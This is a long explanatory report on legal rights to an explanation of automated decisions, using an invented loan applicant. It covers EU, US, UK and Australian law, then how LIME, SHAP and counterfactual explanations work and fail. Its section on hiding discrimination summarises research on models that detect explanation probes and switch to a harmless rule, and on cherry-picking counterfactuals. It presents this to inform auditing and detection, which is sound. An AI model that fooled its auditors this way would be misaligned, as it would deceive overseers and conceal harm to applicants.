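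The risk of gaming varies between features. Suppose Ana learns that each year at her address is worth ten points. If she falsely claimed four years there instead of one, her score would rise from 516 to 546 and she would get the loan. But if she learned how much her debts counted and paid some off, she would be a safer borrower, which the lender should welcome. Even for the address, the lender could ask for proof of residence instead of keeping the rule secret. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for features that applicants can fake and the deployer cannot check.

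### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking these rules. The case began in 2020, when the French authority, CNIL, received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority had already fined Uber 10 million euros for failing to inform drivers and 290 million for transferring their data outside the EU.

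The new fine concerns the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn anything through the platform. The authority found that Uber breached Article 22 by blocking drivers without any human involvement, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

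Uber disputes both the finding and the size of the fine (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters). The company said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It added that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions, so it does not show how many people lost income. The disagreement over permanent deactivation is factual, and a court will have to establish what Uber's staff did.

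Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine may well shrink or disappear. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in GDPR fines announced so far. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum is 4 per cent.

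The drivers get none of the fine, but a Swiss digital rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action to get them compensation, Sterling reports. The EU has also passed a more specific law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account and entitles the worker to an explanation and a review. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

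Regulators and courts have also acted in credit cases more like Ana's. PPC Land reports that the Austrian authority ruled certain automated credit scores unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated an individual's score.

### Decisions that are only partly automated

A lender can often escape Article 22 by having a member of staff make the final decision. Two newer laws cover some of these cases. The first is the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans and applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the decision. The applicant can ask a member of staff for a clear explanation, express a view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. After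 a refusal, the lender has to tell the applicant how to contest it. This is probably the most useful law for someone in Ana's position, because she does not have to prove that the software decided alone.

The second is the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Annex III includes systems used for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

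| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's part in the decision | Software decides alone, or someone else draws strongly on its score | The deployer bases its decision on the output, even if a person decides |
| Systems covered | Any that use personal data | Most high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III |
| Explanation | How the deployer actually used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
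| Contesting the decision | Yes, with human intervention | No separate right |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters mainly where the GDPR does not. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If someone at the lender had written Ana's formula by hand, instead of deriving it from past loans, Article 86 would probably not cover it.

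It is not entirely clear whether people can already use Article 86. The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it on 29 June.

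The postponed duties, such as keeping technical documentation and designing systems for human oversight, are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Commission had not proposed to postpone, so on its wording the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also in Chapter III. A deployer could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk until that rule applies, and that nobody can use Article 86 before then. The applicant could answer that the list is already published. Both arguments are plausible, and until a court decides, Ana would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

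### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU data law that is separate from the amendment to the AI Act. Under the Commission's text, people would no longer have a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The article would instead state that deployers may make such decisions if one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would become easier to use, because a lender could rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

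EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change of form may matter less than it seems, because the Court already allows automated decisions only under the exceptions. The looser contract exception would have a larger practical effect, because Ana could no longer object that the lender's credit officers could have read her application.

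The Council has taken a middle course. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later version, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) of 22 June, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital on the article keeps the Commission's point that, for contracts, a deployer could use software alone even if a human could make the decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the deployer should choose the least intrusive one.

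The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions, so the Council probably kept this approach to Article 22. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, although Germany's reported objections were largely about cookies (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

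Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text. Until they adopt one, Article 22 applies as it stands, and a lender with people available to decide must still show why it needs software to decide alone.

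## What do the United States, Britain and Australia require?

The United States has no general data protection law like the GDPR, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to tell credit applicants why their application was refused. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) lets applicants see and dispute the credit file behind the refusal. Both laws apply whether a person or a model decided, so lenders cannot avoid them by having a member of staff approve a model's decision.

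### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and requiring lenders to give reasons helps to expose it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, adds in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that reasons help people improve their credit or get mistakes corrected.

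A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, the lender must give the specific, principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

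The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor matters. Ana could learn that her short time at her address counted against her without learning why the lender thinks time at an address predicts repayment. Vredenburgh's right to explanation would require that reason too.

The lender also has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average for all applicants. The table applies both methods to Ana, using invented averages.

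| Feature | Ana's points | Average of those who just passed | Ana's gap | Average of all applicants | Ana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +56 | +60 | −4 | +80 | −24 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | −90 | −100 | +10 | −60 | −30 |
| Years at address | +10 | +40 | −30 | +50 | −40 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −60 | 0 | −15 | −45 |

Compared with people who barely passed, Ana lost most of her points on years at her address and a few on income. A notice based on this comparison would leave out her missed payments, because those applicants had missed as many as she had. If she were compared with all applicants, missed payments would be the first reason listed. Both notices would be accurate, but only the second would point Ana to the incorrect entry.

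### Seeing and disputing the file

The FCRA partly makes up for this. A lender that refuses someone even partly because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute mistakes. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Unlike the ECOA's duties, these also bind employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports.

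Ana could therefore find the false record of a missed payment even if the lender's reasons didn't mention it. Once she disputes it, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, which includes contacting whoever reported the missed payment. The agency must correct or delete the entry if it is wrong or if nobody can verify it.

With the entry removed, Ana would score 546, but neither statute obliges the lender to reopen her application. She can apply again, though the lender may have changed its threshold. American credit law lets her contest the data but gives her no appeal against the decision. She can, however, sue under the ECOA for actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, so she doesn't depend entirely on a regulator to act.

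### What remains of the guidance on complex models

Lenders wrote their standard refusal forms for simpler models, and the CFPB twice explained how the duty applies to complex ones. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In effect, lenders could not use a model they were unable to explain. The Dutch authority took a similar position four years later.

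The second circular covered the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample form. Lenders cannot tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If a lender using a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

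Some lawyers thought the CFPB had gone too far. Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected that the bureau had issued the second circular without public input, created legal uncertainty and shown hostility to new technology.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list also includes guidance on what credit agencies must disclose from a person's file, on how thoroughly they must investigate disputes, and on employers' use of algorithmic scores.

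The withdrawal left the statutes and Regulation B in place. The regulation's own official text bars lenders from simply checking the closest listed reason, and requires them to disclose the actual reason even when an applicant would not see how it relates to repayment. Neither statute exempts opaque models. The bureau's examples about professions and shopping no longer have official backing, so lenders have more room to argue about how specific a reason must be. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) warns companies that state regulators, courts and people bringing lawsuits may already have adopted the bureau's views.

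### California: an opt-out or an appeal

Several states have rules that extend beyond credit. California's new regulations under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They apply to businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Smaller businesses must also comply if they handle the data of 100,000 people or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

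The regulations apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a business if a competent person with authority to decide actually reviews the output, though this standard raises its own problems.

A covered business must tell people before it uses the software and explain how it would make the decision if they opted out. Afterwards, people can ask how the software processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. Taft's *Reminder* (2026) notes that the business must give this explanation in plain language.

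People can also opt out of the automated decision, unless the business offers them an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer, and most will probably prefer appeals, because an opt-out requires a second way of deciding for anyone who wants it, whereas an appeal takes extra work only when a person objects. Appeals may suit applicants better too. Ana could appeal after seeing the refusal, but she would have to opt out before she knew that anything had gone wrong.

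Employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal when software only assesses how well applicants could do a job, provided that it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. According to Mondaq, they must still give notice and answer requests for information. Under these rules, Kyle Behm, whose personality test scores kept him out of several jobs, could have asked a covered employer how it had used his scores.

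These regulations would probably not help Ana. The California act behind them exempts most information that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law, and most uses of credit reports, so a Californian who is refused a loan must rely mainly on the two federal statutes.

### Colorado: review where "commercially reasonable"

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what the legislature dropped, including annual impact assessments and a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements mostly concern individual decisions.

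Colorado's law covers more of these decisions than California's regulations do. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to credit, work, housing, insurance or another important service, even if a person makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who mainly interviews the applicants an AI tool ranks highest. The law would probably also apply if a credit officer read Ana's score before refusing her.

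The deployer must disclose that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also explain how the person can find out which system the deployer used, who developed it and where the data came from.

The statute doesn't mention the reasons for the result. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed rules that would require them. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reports that under this draft a deployer would have to state the principal reasons specifically. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a deployer that could not give them would break the rules, so an employer could not use a tool whose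 supplier could not provide them. The department revised the draft in October and adopted final rules on 19 November. Lenders already have to give principal reasons under the ECOA, and they can use one notice for both laws if it meets both sets of requirements.

People can then have incorrect data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Ana could challenge the missed payment but not the 516 points. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, this right covers financial data that Colorado's general privacy law exempts, which makes it more useful to her than anything in the California regulations.

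Ana could also ask for a human to review and reconsider the refusal, but the lender has to agree only to the extent that this is "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists some of the factors that count, such as the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, and whether qualified staff are available. These resemble the factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, except that the company weighs them first and has an interest in the outcome. The rules reduce this problem by requiring a company that refuses a review to support its decision with specific evidence. It seems right to put this burden on the lender because, unlike Ana, it knows what its reviews cost and how often they find mistakes.

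Colorado's law lists public benefits and essential government services among the decisions it covers. But Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law wrote in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments. On Lazar's account, the moral case for explanation is strongest against public authorities. People refused a benefit in Colorado cannot count on this law, though they still have the constitutional right to due process.

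Connecticut has a narrower law, Public Act 26-15, which covers employment decisions. Its requirements begin in 2027. Like Colorado's law, it can apply even when a person has properly reviewed the output, but according to Mondaq, the output must be a substantial factor in the decision.

### The federal challenge to Colorado's law

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's original law. The federal government joined the case two weeks later (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while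 allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

This argument is much weaker against the replacement law, because the legislature removed the duty of care that the government had attacked. A company can provide notice, correction and review without changing its results for any group. But xAI may have other objections, and the case is still open.

On 27 April the court approved both sides' request to limit enforcement. Colorado's attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). The order also covers the new law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, until about 17 December,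 to request the injunction and may decide not to.

Companies must still comply from 1 January, but for now nobody can enforce the rights to notice, correction and review. The law gives that power only to the attorney general and gives individuals no new right to sue. If a lender ignored Ana's request in January while the order was in force, the attorney general could not later penalise it. Even without the order, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. That requirement expires in 2030.

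### Britain: fewer limits, the same safeguards

Britain kept the GDPR as national law when it left the EU, and has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since February 2026. Under the old article, a deployer could let software make a significant decision alone only under one of the three exceptions that the EU also allows. Now it can rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests if the person's interests do not outweigh them. The old limits still apply mainly to sensitive information.

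The safeguards apply after the decision. A deployer must give people information about significant decisions that software has made about them, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result. Ana could no longer argue that the lender should have had a person read her application before the decision, but she could still insist that a person look at it afterwards. This change goes further than the European Commission's proposal, which would loosen only the contract exception.

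The practical difference for loans may be small, since lenders could often rely on the contract exception anyway. The change matters more where the deployer has no contract with the person. The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", and the Act lets ministers decide through regulations what counts as such involvement in particular kinds of case. A future government could therefore narrow the protection without passing a new Act.

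British law still entitles people to ask for meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The EU court's 2025 ruling on what that phrase requires does not bind British courts, although they may consider it. As in the United States, a separate, older law deals with errors in the credit file. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, Ana could find out which credit agency the lender had consulted and ask that agency to remove or amend the false entry.

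### Australia: disclosure in a privacy policy

Australia's new duty is the weakest of these. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. The duty applies if the organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one; if the program uses personal information; and if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests.

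The policy must describe the kinds of information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help to make. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) reports that the Australian privacy regulator counts credit approvals among the decisions covered, and that even a spreadsheet with formulas can count as one of these programs. Organisations that do not comply may face civil penalties.

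The regulator seems inclined to read the duty broadly. The consultation paper that preceded its guidance discussed a job site whose algorithm shows an engineering vacancy mainly to men. According to Mondaq, the example suggests that the regulator may treat such intermediate steps as decisions, even though a woman who never sees the advertisement has not been refused anything.

Even on a broad reading of the duty, Ana would get no explanation of her own refusal. She might read that the lender uses income, debts and repayment history to assess credit applications, which she could have guessed. The disclosure may be more useful to journalists, researchers and the regulator, who can see which organisations use such software and ask further questions. To fix the false entry, Ana would have to use Australia's older privacy and credit reporting rules, which let people see and correct information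 about themselves.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each set of rules offers, on paper, to someone in Ana's position. Where a set of rules does not cover loans like hers, the table shows what it offers to a person it does cover.

| | What triggers the duty | Notice | Individual reasons | Data correction | Human review | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit, or someone uses a credit report against a person | After the decision | Yes, the specific principal reasons | Yes, through the credit agency | No | Federal and state authorities; individuals can sue over many violations |
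| California | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Before use | On request | Only under the state's general privacy law | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| Colorado | Software materially influences the decision | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | The software's role; the August draft rules added principal reasons | Yes, but not of scores or predictions | As far as commercially reasonable | Attorney general only, who cannot yet act |
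| United Kingdom | Software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | Information about the decision, and about the logic on request | Yes | Yes | Data protection regulator and courts |
| Australia | A program makes a significant decision or substantially and directly contributes to it | In the privacy policy | No | Under older privacy rules | No | Privacy regulator |
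| European Union (GDPR) | Software decides alone, or someone draws strongly on its score | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts |

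## How are explanations of an opaque model produced, and how far can they be trusted?

Several of these laws require a lender to say which factors counted against an applicant. Ana's lender can read these factors off its formula, but this is not possible when a model combines hundreds of features in complicated ways. The lender then usually runs separate software to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that is not read directly from the model's workings.

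The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, and PPC Land reports that the Dutch draft guidelines cover all three. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature counted. Counterfactual search finds a change that would have led to a different result. The main question about any of these methods is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is hard to check when nobody can read the model, so Ana's score, which anyone can read, makes a good test case.

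### LIME: a simple copy of the model around one person

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for people who closely resemble one applicant.

To explain Ana's refusal, the software would invent many applicants by randomly altering her details. One might earn 30 thousand instead of 28 thousand and have a debt-to-income ratio of 44 per cent instead of 45. The software would run each invented applicant through the lender's model, which gives this one a score of 522. It would then fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to reproduce these scores as closely as possible, with the applicants most like Ana counting most. The explanation consists of the weights in this formula.

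In symbols, LIME chooses the simple formula g that makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an invented applicant, f(z) is the score from the lender's model, and g(z) is the score from the simple formula. The penalty Ω(g) grows as g becomes more complicated. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and Ana, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

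Ana's score is a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights almost exactly: 2 points for each thousand of income, −2 for each percentage point of debt ratio, 10 for each year at her address and −30 for each missed payment. With a more complicated model, the weights LIME produces depend on settings such as σ, and no simple formula may fit well.

The explanations also depend on which output the lender wants explained. Suppose the lender applies LIME to the refusal instead of the score, and LIME generates only applicants so similar to Ana that none gains the 24 points she lacked. The lender would refuse them all, so LIME would give every feature a weight of zero.

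### SHAP: dividing up the difference from a baseline

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) started instead from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as the players and the difference between Ana's score and a baseline, such as the score of an average applicant, as the payoff.

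The software starts with the baseline applicant and replaces her details with Ana's, one feature at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. The order of replacement can affect these changes, so it averages them over every possible order. With four features there are 24 orders. The share of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is a set of features other than i that already have Ana's values. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i also takes Ana's value. The sum runs over every possible S.

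In Ana's model, no feature's effect depends on another, so the order makes no difference. Each share is the feature's weight times the difference between Ana's value and the baseline value. Compared with an average applicant, her income's share is 2 × (28 − 40) = −24. The table gives all the shares for two invented baselines.

| Feature | Ana | Average applicant | Share | Average approved applicant | Share |
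|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 28 | 40 | −24 | 45 | −34 |
| Debt-to-income ratio (per cent) | 45 | 30 | −30 | 20 | −50 |
| Years at address | 1 | 5 | −40 | 3 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −60 |
| Score | 516 | 655 | −139 | 680 | −164 |

Missed payments come first in both cases. But the second reason changes from Ana's address to her debt ratio, and her address drops to last, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both sets of shares add up correctly. One of the methods in the US commentary on credit refusals also produced the shares measured against the average applicant.

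Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the difference that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole difference, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof doesn't establish which baseline a lender should use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with real applicants who passed, and acknowledges that neither of its ways of choosing the comparison applicants follows from the Shapley rule. It also warns that when software treats several related features as a block, a lender can't tell from a bad result for the block which feature to name in a refusal notice. For example, a bad result for credit cards could come from a high balance or a low limit.

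Shares become harder to interpret when features interact. Suppose the model deducted another 20 points from anyone who had both a debt ratio above 40 per cent and more than one missed payment. SHAP would assign 10 points of this penalty to each feature. Ana could not tell from the shares that fixing either problem would recover all 20 points.

Calculating exact shares also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each extra feature. With 20 features there are more than a million, so the software usually works from a sample. Many of the combinations describe people who are unlikely to exist, which affects whether a dishonest lender can manipulate the result.

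### Counterfactual search: the nearest applicant who would have passed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that doesn't divide up the score at all. The software searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x but gets the desired score y′. It does this by minimising:

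λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing Ana's target of 540. The second is the distance between Ana and the imaginary applicant. The software raises λ, which increases the penalty, until it finds an imaginary applicant close enough to the target.

To measure distance, the paper suggests dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (roughly how far a typical applicant is from the middle one) and adding up the results. A change of 5,000 in income then counts for less if applicants' incomes vary widely. This measure tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

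Ana would reach exactly 540 with an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 33 per cent or 3.4 years at her address. The nearest of these depends on how much applicants vary. If the typical deviations were 12 thousand, 8 percentage points and 3 years, the distances would be 1, 1.5 and 0.8, so the software would report her address. If the typical deviation for address were 2 years, that distance would rise to 1.2 and the software would report her income instead. One fewer missed payment would also have been enough.

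The method holds every other feature constant, so it needs no information about how features affect one another. This makes it easy to use, but it can produce bad advice. Ana now spends 12.6 thousand a year on her debts, which is 45 per cent of her income. The counterfactual raises her income to 40 thousand but keeps the ratio at 45 per cent, which would mean she was spending 18 thousand. If her payments stayed the same, a higher income would lower her ratio, and an income of about 33.1 thousand would be enough to get the loan. The counterfactual therefore overstates the rise she needs by nearly 7 thousand.

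### Different methods, different reasons

LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even in Ana's case. Ranking her features by the size of LIME's weights puts address second, at 10 points a year, while SHAP puts it last when the baseline is the average approved applicant. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. LIME's weight is the effect of one more year at her address, whereas SHAP's share is how much of the gap between Ana and the baseline comes from her having fewer years there. LIME's ranking also depends on the units, so developers often rescale the features first.

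Explanation methods often disagree when applied to real models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreement. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. One contained records from COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, one method's ranking of the features tended to reverse the other's for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed.

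Krishna and colleagues also showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Counterfactuals vary just as much. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant in the German Credit data. When they generated several for a typical applicant using one kind of model, fewer than half also changed the outcome under another kind that had reached the same decision.

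These studies are more than four years old, but newer ones on similar data find much the same. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranked the features of a credit-risk model by their importance across all applicants. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. If individual refusals followed the same pattern, a notice based on LIME could begin with a reason that a notice based on SHAP left out.

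Some of the variation comes from chance. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's results for the same person varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Grouping people's ages into bands changed LIME's ranking less than running LIME again did. Stability also depends on the type of model. On the German Credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME's explanations a stability score of 0.79 for one model built from decision trees and 0.64 for another.

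*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would spare lenders some choices between conflicting explanations, but methods can agree and still be wrong. Checking faithfulness directly is also difficult, because there are several criteria for it and they can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines these conflicts, using US refusal notices as an example. The official US commentary forbids lenders to omit any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal, which assumes there is a fact about which factors were principal reasons. But in Ana's case, whether her address was one of the top two factors depends on the baseline.

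### Hiding discrimination

A lender could also design a model to mislead these methods. LIME and SHAP both test a model on invented people, who often have such unusual combinations of details that software can learn to tell them from real applicants. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents models built to exploit this. They discriminated against real people but switched to a harmless rule whenever the input looked invented, so LIME and SHAP mostly described the harmless rule.

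They tried this on COMPAS records, crime figures for US communities and the German Credit data. The model for the German data used only gender to make its decisions. After the attack, LIME ranked the size of the loan instalments relative to income as the most important feature for 91 per cent of the people tested. On the other two datasets, where the model decided by race, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first every time. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. It removed the feature the model really used from first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases with one irrelevant feature, but only in about 70 per cent with two.

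The attack had limits. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP matched the original discriminatory model on only 75 to 91 per cent of real cases, so hiding the discrimination changed some decisions. A lender using the attack would be committing fraud, and an inspector with access to its code could find the evidence.

Later research describes manipulation that would be much easier to deny. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that changing how a developer groups ages into bands can change SHAP's results, and that software can search for the grouping that best serves the developer's purpose. Developers often group ages for ordinary reasons, so an auditor would struggle to prove bad intent. The paper recommends that audits cover both the data preparation and the model. A lender that explains its decisions with counterfactuals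 may not need any technical manipulation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that when a decision has many true counterfactuals, whoever provides the explanation can often choose one that avoids a sensitive feature such as race.

There has been some progress in detecting misleading explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested a measure called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. But this was a test against a known attack. A survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), cites a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair, even when everyone can see its decisions, if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

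### What an attribution cannot tell you

An attribution that is carefully calculated and honestly reported can still mislead someone who uses it to decide what to do. A more complicated lending model might generally give more points for higher incomes, but with a dip just above Ana's income of 28 thousand. SHAP could still give her income a share of −24, because it lowers her score by 24 points relative to the average applicant's. She would naturally conclude that earning slightly more would raise her score, when it would actually lower it.

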